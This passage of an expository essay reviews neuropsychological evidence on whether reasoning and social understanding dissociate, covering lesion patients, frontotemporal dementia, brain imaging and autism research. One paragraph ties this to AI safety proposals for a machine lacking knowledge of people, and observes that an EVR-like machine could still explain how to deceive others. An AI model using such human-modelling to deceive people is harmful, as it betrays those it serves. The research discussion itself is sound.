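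Recovery can also exaggerate a separation. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged an artificial neural network that read single words, then retrained it. Just after the damage, the network performed only slightly better on some kinds of word than on others, but retraining turned this small difference into a strong dissociation. A patient tested a year after a stroke may therefore have a more uneven profile than the stroke itself produced.

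A well-established double dissociation between reasoning and social understanding would be good evidence that some process contributes more to one than to the other. It would be weaker evidence that the brain has a part dedicated to understanding people. But a patient who reasons well and cannot understand people shows that a mind can have the first ability without the second, whether or not the brain has such a part.

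How well the spared ability survives also matters. In Plaut's network, damage that hit one kind of word harder still harmed the other. After severe clean-up damage, the network read fewer than half of the abstract words, even though these were the less affected kind. A patient whose social understanding collapsed while their reasoning stayed fully normal would be harder to explain with a network like Plaut's.

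### Conditions present from early life

An adult with a brain injury had a fully developed mind before the damage, whereas someone with autism or Williams syndrome (a rare genetic condition) developed atypically from the start. Some psychologists have nevertheless applied the same reasoning to both groups, for example by explaining autism as a fault in a dedicated theory of mind processor in an otherwise normal mind.

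The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought this was a mistake. *The clue is in the genes . . . or is it?* (2002) argues that the specialised systems of an adult brain may be a result of development rather than its starting point. If so, typical infants do not yet have a finished theory of mind system that other infants could lack. She accepted that biology constrains development from the start, but *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998) describes those early constraints as less detailed and less specific to one kind of task than adult abilities suggest.

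A small, general difference could grow into a large, specific one. For example, an infant who is slightly slow to process rapid changes in sights and sounds might learn less from faces and speech, which change quickly. She might then pay them less attention and get less practice with people, while still learning normally about wooden blocks, which stay still. By the age of ten, she may be poor at understanding people and good at puzzles, although nothing specifically social was missing at birth. Her good puzzle scores could also be misleading, because she may use a different method from other children.

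Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2005) apply this argument to language in *Can Developmental Disorders Reveal the Component Parts of the Human Language Faculty?* Other researchers had compared people with Williams syndrome to children with specific language impairment, who have trouble with language for no obvious reason. They claimed that the two groups' different profiles revealed the components of language, and perhaps even the genes behind each one. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith argue that the differences are too fine-grained for genes alone to explain, and that development must have produced much of the pattern.

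In their *Commentary on Thomas*, James McClelland and Gary Lupyan cite Plaut's network to argue that the traditional reasoning is unsafe for disorders that begin in adulthood as well as those that begin in childhood. Karmiloff-Smith's argument leaves open the possibility that some early differences are specifically social. Researchers have to establish whether any are for each condition, ideally by following children from infancy.

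Developmental conditions provide evidence that adult injuries cannot. An engineer who at fifty loses the ability to understand people may have relied on it for decades to learn from teachers and colleagues. A good engineer who never had typical social ability would show that learning engineering does not require it. To be sure of this, researchers would need to check that the person had not gained the same understanding through compensation, such as explicitly reasoning out what other people probably think.

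## Brain damage that separates reasoning from social understanding

Damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, often makes people worse at dealing with others, and it also tends to make them worse at solving new problems. To show that the two abilities can separate, researchers first have to rule out that weaker reasoning is causing the social difficulties.

### Patients with frontal damage

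Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, studied 44 people in Britain and Argentina with frontal damage, mostly from strokes or the removal of tumours. On a fluid intelligence test of matrices and other shape puzzles, the patients had an average IQ of 91, while 33 healthy people averaged 104. Judging by a reading test, the two groups had been equally able before the brain damage.

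Both groups took two classic tests of executive functions. In one, they worked out by trial and error whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and had to adapt when the rule changed. In the other, they had one minute per letter to think of words beginning with F, A and S. The patients did worse on both. But people with higher fluid intelligence do better on these tests, so anyone who has lost some of it should do worse, even if nothing else is wrong.

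The patients' fluid intelligence was about 0.8 standard deviations below the healthy group's, and fluid intelligence correlated with performance on the card test at 0.61. The loss of fluid intelligence alone should therefore have put them about 0.61 × 0.8, or 0.5, standard deviations behind on the card test, which matches the actual gap.

Of the 44 patients, 21 also took the faux pas test and a multitasking test called the hotel task, alongside 25 new healthy participants. The hotel task gives people 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as compiling bills and sorting coins. They can't finish them all, so the ideal is to spend three minutes on each. They also have to remember to open and close the garage doors at set times. These are the results, with the gaps between patients and healthy participants in standard deviations:

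| | Patients | Healthy participants | Actual gap | Gap expected from fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-sorting errors | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Words produced | 34.1 | 42.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Faux pas stories judged correctly (of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hotel task: seconds away from ideal timing | 585 | 319 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The expected gaps are rough, and the last two assume that the 21 patients had lost as much fluid intelligence as the whole group. Roca and colleagues found a similar pattern when they adjusted statistically for fluid intelligence. After that adjustment, the patients were no longer significantly worse at sorting cards or producing words, but they were still worse at the faux pas test and the hotel task.

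The patients' social problems were therefore greater than their loss of reasoning could explain. But the problems were mild, since the patients still judged seven out of every eight stories correctly. Their reasoning had also declined, so the study does not show that people can lose social understanding while their reasoning stays intact.

The missing ability may not have been specifically social either. After the adjustment, the patients were still worse at three other tasks: explaining proverbs, holding back a response, and completing sentences with an unrelated word. Across patients and healthy participants together, people who did worse than expected on one of the five remaining tasks tended to do worse on the others, though this was less clear among the patients alone. Patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe tended to do worse (r = −0.59). Perhaps the damage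 impaired a process that people use both to divide their time between jobs and to notice tactless remarks.

The social tests also gave conflicting results. The patients scored 13.9 out of 17 on an early version of the Eyes Test, compared with 14.2 for the healthy participants, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This version offered only two answers for each photograph, and with about twenty people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate impairment. For the faux pas test, the researchers reported a single score that combined two errors, missing a real blunder and seeing one that wasn't there. Someone who makes the second error may be thinking too much about other people's feelings.

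The patients also offered a way to test Godfrey Thomson's idea that reasoning tests draw on many separate processes. Suppose matrix puzzles depend equally on two processes, A and B, in different parts of the frontal lobes. A patient who has lost much of A can match a healthy person's puzzle score only if their B is unusually good. So patients with damage to A should do worse on tests of A, and better on tests of B, than healthy people with the same puzzle scores. But Roca and colleagues found no significant differences in card sorting or word production between patients with damage in different frontal areas. This fits a single general loss better than many separate ones, though there were only 7 to 14 patients in each group.

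Other researchers have disputed the claim that fluid intelligence explains the classic impairments. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* studied another group of frontal patients, who were 1.3 standard deviations behind healthy people at producing words but only about 0.5 behind in fluid intelligence. They were still significantly worse at producing words after the study adjusted for fluid intelligence. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluid intelligence cannot fully account for this skill. If so, many effects of frontal damage go beyond a loss of fluid intelligence, and the faux pas result is less distinctive than it first appears.

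### Multiple sclerosis and head injuries

Members of the same team repeated the comparison in people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the insulation around nerve fibres and disrupts communication between parts of the brain. In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis*, Goitia, Bruno and colleagues (2020) tested 36 patients with mild physical symptoms and 42 healthy people. The patients scored 9.2 on a set of matrix puzzles and the healthy group 12.0, a gap of about one standard deviation. The patients also did worse on three classic tests of executive function, but these differences were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for matrix scores.

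On the faux pas test, the patients scored 17.5 out of 20 and the healthy people 19.4, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. The gap remained highly significant after the adjustment, and also when Goitia and colleagues adjusted for fatigue or depression instead. Within each group, the correlation between matrix scores and faux pas scores was only about 0.10. The true correlation may be higher, because most healthy people get nearly full marks on the faux pas test and one short matrix test is an imperfect measure of reasoning. But even a correlation of 0.5 would predict a gap of only 0.5 standard deviations, about a third of the actual one.

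The patients with multiple sclerosis did about as well as the healthy people on the hotel task, so their difficulty with the faux pas stories probably did not come from a general problem with managing several goals. Such a problem was a possible explanation for the frontal patients' difficulty. But multiple sclerosis affects many parts of the brain, so this study cannot show which damage caused the difficulty.

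Social problems are also common after serious head injuries. Calvillo and Irimia (2020), in *Neuroimaging and Psychometric Assessment of Mild Cognitive Impairment After Traumatic Brain Injury*, cite a meta-analysis in which 13 to 39 percent of people with moderate or severe injuries had significant difficulty recognising emotions. In one study, about 30 percent had problems with personal relationships roughly ten years after the injury. Calvillo and Irimia say these social difficulties seem independent of other cognitive problems. But head injuries often cause depression and anxiety, which can affect both test scores and friendships.

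### Where damage impairs reasoning

Researchers can use brain scans to learn which kinds of damage affect an ability. In the simplest method, they divide the scans into small cubes, called voxels, and compare the test scores of patients with and without damage in each one. This can be misleading, because strokes and tumours often damage the same neighbouring areas. A voxel may appear important for reasoning only because people with damage there usually also have damage to a more important area.

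*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) used methods designed to separate these effects. The study compared 165 healthy people with 227 patients who had damage to one side of the brain, using 12 items from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. The 146 patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy people, especially if the damage was on the right. The 81 patients with damage elsewhere did about as well as the healthy people.

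This makes it more plausible that damage outside the frontal lobes could impair social understanding but not abstract reasoning. The study had no measure of social ability, so it did not test this directly. It also excluded patients with serious language or perceptual problems, who would have been more likely to fail the puzzles for other reasons.

The researchers disagree about how widely reasoning is spread across the brain. John Duncan, one of Roca's co-authors, thinks fluid intelligence depends on a "multiple-demand network", a set of regions that become active during many difficult tasks. They are mainly in the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes, which are towards the top and back of the brain. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010), Woolgar, Parr, Duncan and colleagues linked lower fluid intelligence to damage in particular frontal and parietal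 areas. But Cipolotti and colleagues found that neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the network affected matrix scores. Only 23 of the 176 patients with scans had no damage to the network, so the study may have missed a small effect.

Both research groups agree that frontal damage can impair reasoning. In Roca's study, damage at the front of the right frontal lobe was associated with difficulties beyond the loss of fluid intelligence, including on the faux pas test. A large right frontal injury could therefore easily harm both reasoning and social understanding, even if they depend on different tissue, so patients with frontal damage are not the best group for testing whether one can be impaired without the other.

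### Emotional intelligence and general intelligence

Barbey, Colom and Grafman (2012), in *Distributed neural system for emotional intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, measured emotional and general intelligence in 152 people with brain injuries. Participants with higher general intelligence had higher emotional intelligence, and both depended on a shared network of frontal, temporal and parietal brain regions. The University of Illinois' *Researchers map emotional intelligence in the brain* explains that the participants were Vietnam veterans injured in combat.

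This is evidence against a complete separation, but some of the overlap may come from the tests. Barbey's team measured emotional intelligence with the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, which requires people to understand words for emotions. The general intelligence test also includes vocabulary and other verbal tasks. *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence* (Martín-Aguiar, Fernández-Berrocal and Megías-Robles, 2026) reports that the areas linked to low emotional intelligence in Barbey's study included the brain's main language network. A veteran with damage there could do badly on both tests because of problems with language. Even where the same voxel matters for both abilities, the many nerve cells in it may do different things.

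Emotional intelligence also seems to have separable parts. *The neural bases of key competencies of emotional intelligence* (Krueger, Barbey and colleagues, 2009) compared 17 veterans with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, 21 with damage to the lower middle part and 29 with no brain injury. According to Martín-Aguiar and colleagues, damage to the upper outer part was associated with lower scores for perceiving emotions and using them in thinking, and damage to the lower middle part with lower scores for understanding and managing emotions. *Lesion Mapping the Four-Factor Structure of Emotional Intelligence* (Operskalski, Paul and colleagues, 2015) found that perceiving and managing emotions relied on brain areas that only partly overlapped.

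These three studies all recruited participants from the same long-running study of American veterans, so they do not independently confirm one another. The participants with brain injuries were all men, and their average age was in the late fifties.

### EVR and the use of social knowledge

The best-known patient with good reasoning and disastrous social decisions is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was an accountant who had a large tumour removed from beneath his frontal lobes at 35. His IQ remained well above average, and he passed the usual tests of executive function, including card sorting. But he went into business with a man his family had warned him about and lost his savings. He was repeatedly fired, and two marriages ended in divorce. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours because he compared each one's menu, seating and atmosphere.

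EVR seems to have kept both his technical ability and his knowledge of what a sensible person would do, but he could not use that social knowledge to run his own life. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio described awkward social situations to him and asked him to think of possible responses and predict what would happen next. He did at least as well as healthy people.

Damasio thought EVR had lost the emotional signals that normally steer people away from bad choices. A healthy person feels uneasy about a dubious business partner before they have thought it through. Someone without that feeling can list the risks correctly and still not be put off by them. This explanation remains controversial, but it fits the fact that EVR did well when he only had to talk about a situation.

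The safety proposals described earlier depend on the difference between lacking knowledge of people and failing to use it. A machine that resembled EVR would still have a detailed model of what people think and how they react. It might make poor decisions in its own dealings with people, but it could tell someone else how to deceive them. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted a machine without this knowledge, which EVR still had.

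### GT and BM

In 2004, Chris Bird and colleagues described a very different patient, GT. A rare kind of stroke had damaged the middle of her frontal lobes on both sides. According to Di Tella and colleagues, her executive functions were severely impaired, but she could still work out what other people believed and what they felt.

This was surprising because scans had shown that the same area becomes active when healthy people think about others' minds. The neurologist Benito Damasceno offers several explanations in an abstract for the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* (2007). Theory of mind may depend on such a widespread network that the undamaged parts are enough, patients may recover after the injury, or the tests may not measure what researchers think they do. He adds that several of his own patients with damage to both frontal lobes also did well on theory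 of mind tests, so GT is probably not an isolated case.

BM had the opposite pattern. Cordelia Fine and colleagues reported in 2001 that he had damage to the left amygdala, a small, deep brain structure involved in emotion, probably since birth or early childhood. He was severely impaired on tests of theory of mind but did well on a wide range of executive tests. GT and BM therefore form a double dissociation between theory of mind and executive functions. Di Tella and colleagues cite a review of 24 studies with a more moderate conclusion, that the two may share some mechanisms but are still distinct.

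BM is probably the closest of these patients to someone who can think clearly but does not understand people. But the cause of his difficulties is uncertain. He had diagnoses of schizophrenia and Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, and either could have affected his theory of mind even without the damage to his amygdala. Because the damage occurred so early, it may also have changed how he learned about people as a child instead of removing an ability he would otherwise have had.

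### The temporoparietal junction

In 2004, Dana Samson and colleagues studied three patients with damage to the left temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The usual false-belief task requires people to ignore what they know, so a patient might fail it because of poor self-control. The researchers used a version that avoids this problem.

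In their videos, a woman sees which of two boxes contains an object and then leaves the room. A man swaps the boxes. The woman comes back and points to a box to help the viewer find the object. Viewers have not seen where the object is, so they don't have to ignore their own knowledge of its location. They have to realise that the woman doesn't know about the swap and choose the box she didn't point to. The three patients did badly at this even though they coped with similar videos that tested memory and attention.

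Samson's team concluded that the left temporoparietal junction is necessary for reasoning about beliefs. However, in 2007, Ian Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave some of the same patients a task about a photograph. For example, someone photographs a cup on a table and then moves the cup to a shelf, and the patient has to say where the cup is in the photograph. This task has the same structure as a false-belief task, except that what is out of date is a photograph instead of a person's belief.

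Patients who failed the belief task tended to fail the photograph task too. This suggests they had trouble with any representation that no longer matched reality, including non-social ones. The same difficulty could affect technical work. For instance, an engineer checking an old wiring diagram has to keep track of how it differs from the current wiring. The damage may therefore have affected a general skill that is especially useful for understanding people.

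### Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia

Some people lose their social ability gradually through behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease that mainly affects the frontal lobes, the front of the temporal lobes and the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain. In an abstract for the same symposium, the neurologist Marsel Mesulam says patients keep their language and memory but lose insight and judgment. They often shoplift, gamble impulsively or behave in sexually inappropriate ways, and show no remorse.

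Mesulam also lists major problems with working memory, problem solving and other executive functions, so the disease is not purely social, though it may look that way at first. Probably few of these patients could keep working as engineers. Sandra Weintraub, another speaker, reports that they are less able to live independently than people who have had a language-destroying form of the disease for a similar time.

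Reviewing their earlier work in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014) report that social understanding declines further than reasoning in patients with frontotemporal dementia, frontal damage or Parkinson's disease. In their studies, loss of fluid intelligence explained these patients' classic executive impairments, but it generally did not explain their difficulties with multitasking and social tests.

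Frontotemporal dementia also shows why researchers need to test understanding and behaviour separately. A patient who shoplifts may not realise that the shopkeeper will be upset, or may realise it and not care. Damasceno mentions patients who scored normally on theory of mind tests, so for at least some of them, not caring seems the more likely explanation.

### Brain activity in healthy people

In 2013, Anthony Jack and colleagues scanned the brains of 45 healthy students while they solved problems presented in text and on video. Some problems required them to work out what people were thinking, and others how a physical object or mechanism behaved. The two kinds of problem activated different brain networks, and each kind reduced activity in the other network to below its resting level.

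Jack's team suggested that the brain struggles to think in both ways at once. This could explain why someone absorbed in a technical problem may not notice that a colleague is upset. But the finding is about what people do at a given moment, and a person can switch between the two networks many times a day and be excellent at using both.

In 2016, Jason Fischer and colleagues scanned the brains of people watching videos of unstable block towers. Several frontal and parietal regions were more active when participants judged which way a tower would fall than when they judged whether it had more blue or yellow blocks. The same regions were also more active when people predicted the movement of dots that bounced like physical objects than when they predicted the movement of dots that interacted like people. However, these regions overlapped with areas that are active during many difficult tasks,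 so they probably do more than predict how objects move.

Brain activity is weaker evidence than brain damage, because an area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Cipolotti and colleagues note that language often activates both sides of the brain, but usually only damage to the left side disrupts it. GT had lost much of an area that is active during theory of mind tasks, and she still passed them. The imaging studies show that reasoning about objects and reasoning about people use partly different brain areas, but they don't show that either could work normally without the areas the other uses.

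### Technical work after brain damage

None of these studies tested patients on engineering. They measured fluid intelligence, IQ or executive functions, mostly with short puzzles that had clear instructions. The physical reasoning in the imaging studies is closer to engineering, but the participants were healthy, and predicting how a few blocks will fall is very different from designing a bridge.

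Frontal damage can spare people's performance on puzzles and still ruin their ability to work. Roca, Manes and colleagues describe the "frontal lobe mystery", in which some patients do remarkably well on many tests but have obvious problems in everyday life. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) explains that complex, realistic tasks can detect difficulties that classic tests miss. An engineering project is much more like the hotel task than a matrix puzzle, because an engineer has to divide time between many parts of a design, remember deadlines and decide when a solution is good enough.

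EVR could solve the reasoning problems psychologists gave him, but he could probably not have managed a large engineering project. His employers fired him partly because he was disorganised and spent too long on unimportant details. To show that technical ability can survive the loss of social understanding, researchers would need to test a patient who had been an engineer before the injury. They would have to compare the patient's designs from before and after, and check that the patient had lost the ability to understand people, rather than just using it badly.

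## Autism and Williams syndrome

Neuropsychologists have not yet described an engineer who lost the ability to understand people and continued to design things. But some people who have always found others hard to understand do technical work at a very high level, and some of them are autistic.

Autism is a condition present from early childhood. Autistic people communicate and relate to others differently from most people, and often have strong interests, a need for routine or unusual sensitivity to sound and light. Their abilities vary widely, from people who never speak to people who lecture for a living. Some have an intellectual disability, some have very high IQs, and a minority have savant skills. Many of the studies described here recruited people diagnosed with Asperger syndrome, an older term for autism without an early delay in language or general development.

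### False beliefs and false photographs

The best-known experiment on autism and theory of mind used a false-belief task with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave this task to three groups of children. A child's verbal mental age is the age at which a typical child has the same vocabulary.

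| | Children | Average age | Average verbal mental age | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typical | 27 | 4 years 5 months | assumed equal to age | 23 (85%) |

Every child could say where the marble really was and where it had been at the start, so they had all followed the story. In a second round, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket. The 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the pocket, just as they had pointed to the box the first time, so they were answering as if Sally knew what they knew, rather than guessing or being contrary.

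Low general ability cannot easily explain this, because the children with Down's syndrome had lower IQs and smaller vocabularies, yet nearly all passed. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that the autistic children had a specific difficulty representing mental states. *Prior Knowledge, Episodic Control and Theory of Mind in Autism* calls the difference between young autistic and typical children on such tasks well established. In 1998, Nurit Yirmiya and colleagues pooled many studies and found a less sharp contrast with other disabilities. People with intellectual disabilities also did worse than typical children on tests of theory of mind, though the difficulty was more severe in autism.

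The false-photograph task, which researchers also used with brain-damaged patients, helps show whether the difficulty is specific to reasoning about minds. *Studies of Theory of Mind*, by Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, describes two experiments from the early 1990s that used a Polaroid camera to give the task to autistic children. The children usually answered correctly, although many failed the false-belief task. But patients with damage to the left temporoparietal junction who had difficulty with one task tended to have difficulty with the other.

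However, an old photograph correctly shows where the object was when someone took the picture, whereas Sally is wrong about where the marble is now. A fairer comparison would use something non-mental that misrepresents the present. In 2005, Dermot Bowler and colleagues used a toy train whose destination children had to predict from a signal that was sometimes wrong. Children who failed this task tended to fail the false-belief task too, whether or not they were autistic, and differences in verbal mental age did not fully explain the link. Part of the difficulty may therefore be in reasoning about any misleading representation.

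Beate Sodian and Uta Frith compared deception with a physical way of getting the same result. Children had to stop a thief puppet from taking a sweet out of a box. In one version they could lock the box, and in the other they could only tell the thief that it was locked. Autistic children could generally use the lock but had trouble with the lie. This is probably the neatest demonstration that technical and social ability can separate, because the goal was the same both times and only the means changed from mechanical to social. But the participants were children, so the result is weak evidence about what autistic adults can do.

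### People with high technical ability

*A mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist with Asperger syndrome* (Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, 1999) describes the closest human match to a machine that is strong at engineering and weak at understanding people. The mathematician was a professor who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and the other two were university students. All three took a test of reading mental states from photographs of eyes and a test of "folk physics", the everyday understanding of how objects and mechanisms behave.

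Baron-Cohen and colleagues reported that the three were bad at judging mental states from photographs of eyes. They had no difficulty telling from the same photographs whether the person was a man or a woman, and they reasoned well about physical problems. The researchers took this as strong evidence that theory of mind is independent of IQ, executive function and reasoning about the physical world.

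That conclusion is much broader than the evidence. Three people took one social test, which was closer to a test of emotion recognition than of theory of mind. Teaching mathematics also requires a fair idea of what students know. The study shows that a person can do outstanding technical work while having trouble with at least one social skill, but not how far that trouble extends.

Even the mathematician's difficulty with the Eyes Test is uncertain, so his case is weak evidence. In a 2003 book, Baron-Cohen wrote that the man had scored 25 out of 36, and that people typically scored 30. The pseudonymous blog post *Mathematician's test score does not add up* (Incorrect Pleasures, 2011) objected that 25 was a normal score. Baron-Cohen's own published figures support the objection, since 25 is only a third of a standard deviation below the average of his general-population sample, or about 95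 on an IQ-style scale. The 1999 study may have used an earlier version of the test with 25 photographs, so he could have done worse on that occasion.

*Studies of Theory of Mind* reports a larger comparison, in which fifteen boys with Asperger syndrome took a children's version of the Eyes Test and a 20-question test of folk physics. The boys all attended the same special school and had an average IQ of 97. Children could answer the physics questions from everyday experience, and their teachers confirmed that no lesson had covered them.

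The boys scored 16.3 on the physics test, roughly two standard deviations above average. Other boys of about 12 scored 10.6, and girls scored 9.9. On the Eyes Test, the boys scored 12.6 out of 28, about the same as typical children aged six to eight, while 10- to 12-year-olds scored between 20 and 21. On IQ-style scales, these results would be around 130 for physics and 50 for the Eyes Test.

The second figure exaggerates the difficulty. The researchers began with 36 photographs, kept the 28 for which most of the typical 10- to 12-year-olds had chosen the intended answer, and then compared the autistic boys with those same children. This selection was bound to raise the typical children's scores more than anyone else's. The comparison children also had not taken IQ tests, and different groups of them took the two tests, so nobody could check how unusual such a gap was among them.

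The boys who did well on the physics test did only as well on Raven's matrices as their mental age predicted, so their advantage was in understanding physical things and not in abstract reasoning generally. Several had strong interests in machines, vehicles or electricity, and a boy who spends his free time on such things will learn how they work. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that a genetic difference in either physical or social understanding could start this process, by leading a child to spend more time with objects and less with people. This resembles Karmiloff-Smith's account of how a small early difference can grow into a large one, and it is one reason not to treat autism as an otherwise typical mind with a part missing.

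Among the 15 boys, those who did better at physics tended to do worse on the Eyes Test (r = −0.63). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to −0.86. But the large collections of test scores described earlier show a positive correlation between technical and social ability across the population, so any trade-off between the two must be confined to particular groups.

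### Empathising and systemising

Baron-Cohen later developed these ideas into the empathising-systemising theory. Empathising is recognising what others feel or think and responding with an appropriate emotion. Systemising is the drive to analyse or build systems that follow rules, such as engines, timetables or computer programs. The theory predicts that autistic people will on average score lower than others on empathising and at least as high on systemising.

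The largest test of the theory is Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues' *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences* (2018). More than 670,000 people, of whom 36,648 reported an autism diagnosis, filled in short questionnaires on a website made for a British television documentary. The researchers classified people by the difference between their two scores:

| | Systemising higher | Balanced | Empathising higher |
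|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic men | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| Non-autistic women | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Autistic men | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Autistic women | 50% | 27% | 23% |

These are differences of degree. Nearly a quarter of the autistic women had the profile that the theory associates with not being autistic. The two groups of men differed by about 0.4 standard deviations on empathising and 0.3 on systemising. If the scores follow bell curves, about a third of autistic men rate themselves as more empathetic than the average non-autistic man does. Szakal and Crespi (2026) combined 34 studies in *Does the Extreme Male Brain Hypothesis of Autism Apply More to Females* and found a larger gap between autistic and non-autistic people on empathising than on systemising. A social difference is therefore more typical of autism than a technical advantage.

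The main weakness of all this evidence is that it relies on people's descriptions of themselves. The systemising questionnaire asks about interests and habits, and someone can love machines without being good at designing them. Research on emotional intelligence has found that people's ratings of themselves barely match their test scores. An autistic person who has heard all their life that they lack empathy may also rate their own empathy lower as a result. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-report and that their questionnaires may overlap.

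Self-report may also explain why the questionnaire results seem to conflict with the test scores. Empathising and systemising had a correlation of −0.21 in the main survey and practically zero in a second sample, whereas tests of the two abilities correlate positively. People probably think of themselves as interested either in people or in things, even if they are good with both, so the questionnaires are better evidence about what people like than about what they can do.

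In the survey, people working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics scored higher than others on systemising and lower on empathising, but autistic people were no more likely than anyone else to work in those fields. An earlier study of 1,000 families, summarised in *Studies of Theory of Mind*, found that the fathers and grandfathers of autistic children were more than twice as likely to be engineers as those of children with other disabilities. Barriers in hiring and at work may keep autistic people out of jobs they would be good at, so the survey doesn't settle whether they have a technical advantage, but it is a reason not to assume that any particular autistic person has one.

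Greenberg and colleagues also caution against reading low scores as a lack of feeling for others. They think the difficulty is mainly in recognising mental states, and cite experiments in which autistic people's emotional response to others appeared intact. Someone who finds others confusing is more likely to avoid them than to exploit them. They see the opposite pattern in psychopathy, where people understand what others feel but are not moved by it.

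### Who passes the tests

Four of the 20 autistic children passed the original doll test, and many autistic adults pass every standard version. In 1995, Francesca Happé pooled the results of 70 autistic people and 70 typical children who had each taken two false-belief tasks. Typical children had a 50% chance of passing both tasks at a verbal mental age of about four, while autistic participants reached the same chance at a little over nine.

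Two explanations fit this finding. Autistic children with good language may use it to reason out the answer in words, while other children recognize it without that reasoning. Alternatively, better theory of mind may help children learn words faster, because they understand what speakers have in mind. Both may be true. Most autistic people with good language eventually pass, so the task shows a late development in them rather than a permanent absence.

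Researchers then tried harder tests, including some on beliefs about beliefs, such as where Mary thinks John will look. A subgroup of autistic people passed those as well. But *Another advanced test of theory of mind* explains that such tasks only go up to a mental age of about six, so an adult who passes them may still have difficulties.

Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen (1999) selected autistic adults who could pass standard theory-of-mind tests and gave them short stories in which characters lie, joke or speak sarcastically. The adults had to explain why a character had said something untrue. Their explanations often involved thoughts and feelings, but fitted the situation less often than those of non-autistic adults. For example, someone might describe a sarcastic remark as a joke. These adults plainly knew that other people have minds, but they found it harder to choose the right interpretation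 from several possible ones.

Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau, the strongest critics of the theory-of-mind account, argued in a 2019 review that the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind has failed empirically and harms autistic people. They listed findings that later researchers could not reproduce, and showed that tests of theory of mind often fail to correlate with one another or to predict autistic traits, empathy or social behaviour. They also pointed out that other groups have trouble with these tests. Deaf children whose parents don't sign fluently, for instance, are often late to pass false-belief tasks, apparently because they have had less access to conversation.

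This critique is convincing against the claim that autistic people in general lack a theory of mind, which the data never supported, since even the first study included children who passed. It is less convincing against the weaker claim that autistic people find many of these tests harder on average. Language cannot explain the whole difference in the doll experiment, because the children with Down's syndrome had much smaller vocabularies. But if the tests don't predict how people get on with others, a low average score is little evidence of social ability outside the laboratory.

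Autistic people may also reach their answers differently. A meta-analysis of 18 studies compared Eyes Test scores with IQ. Non-autistic people with higher overall and verbal IQs did better, but among autistic people, higher performance IQ (measured with puzzles and patterns instead of words) was associated with lower scores. The researchers suggested that autistic people use a different method on the test, which may depend less on verbal ability.

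That negative relationship looks like the one among the 15 boys, but the evidence for it is not much stronger. Eighteen studies are few for comparing several kinds of IQ in two groups, and they recruited different sorts of people. In Baker's larger collection of Eyes Test studies, such correlations also vary widely between samples. The result is a good reason not to assume that a correlation measured in the general population applies to autistic people, but it is not good evidence that being better at puzzles makes anyone worse at reading faces.

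### Compensation

Some autistic people get on well with others even though they do poorly on tests of theory of mind. Lucy Livingston and Francesca Happé call this compensation. The person gets the usual result in a different way, while the underlying difficulty remains. For example, someone who cannot tell intuitively whether a friend is lying or joking could learn an explicit rule that an untrue statement is probably a joke if the speaker is laughing and probably a lie if not. Simply copying everyone else's laughter would only hide the difficulty, which the researchers call masking or camouflaging.

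Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018), in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, tried to find out who compensates. They studied 136 young people aged 10 to 15, of whom 101 met the criteria for autism and 35 had milder autistic traits. To measure theory of mind, they showed participants four animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks or feels, for example by coaxing or tricking it. Participants described what was happening and could score up to 8. A trained observer also spent time with each participant and rated their social behaviour.

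Of the 136, 82 had low scores on the animations. About half of these had relatively few social difficulties in the observer's eyes, and the researchers called them high compensators. The others were low compensators. These are the two groups' average scores:

| | Low compensators (40) | High compensators (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Social difficulties seen by observer | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Theory of mind (of 8) | 2.2 | 2.7 |
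| IQ | 86 | 95 |
| Verbal IQ | 84 | 93 |
| Executive functions (of 100) | 75 | 83 |
| Self-reported anxiety (of 108) | 23 | 31 |

The high compensators had better verbal ability and better executive functions, and the difference in executive functions remained after the researchers adjusted for verbal ability. This makes sense if compensating means remembering rules, choosing the right one and suppressing a first reaction during a conversation. The groups did not differ noticeably in their attention to detail or in autistic traits unrelated to social life, such as repetitive behaviour. Livingston and colleagues therefore think the high compensators do not simply have a milder form of autism.

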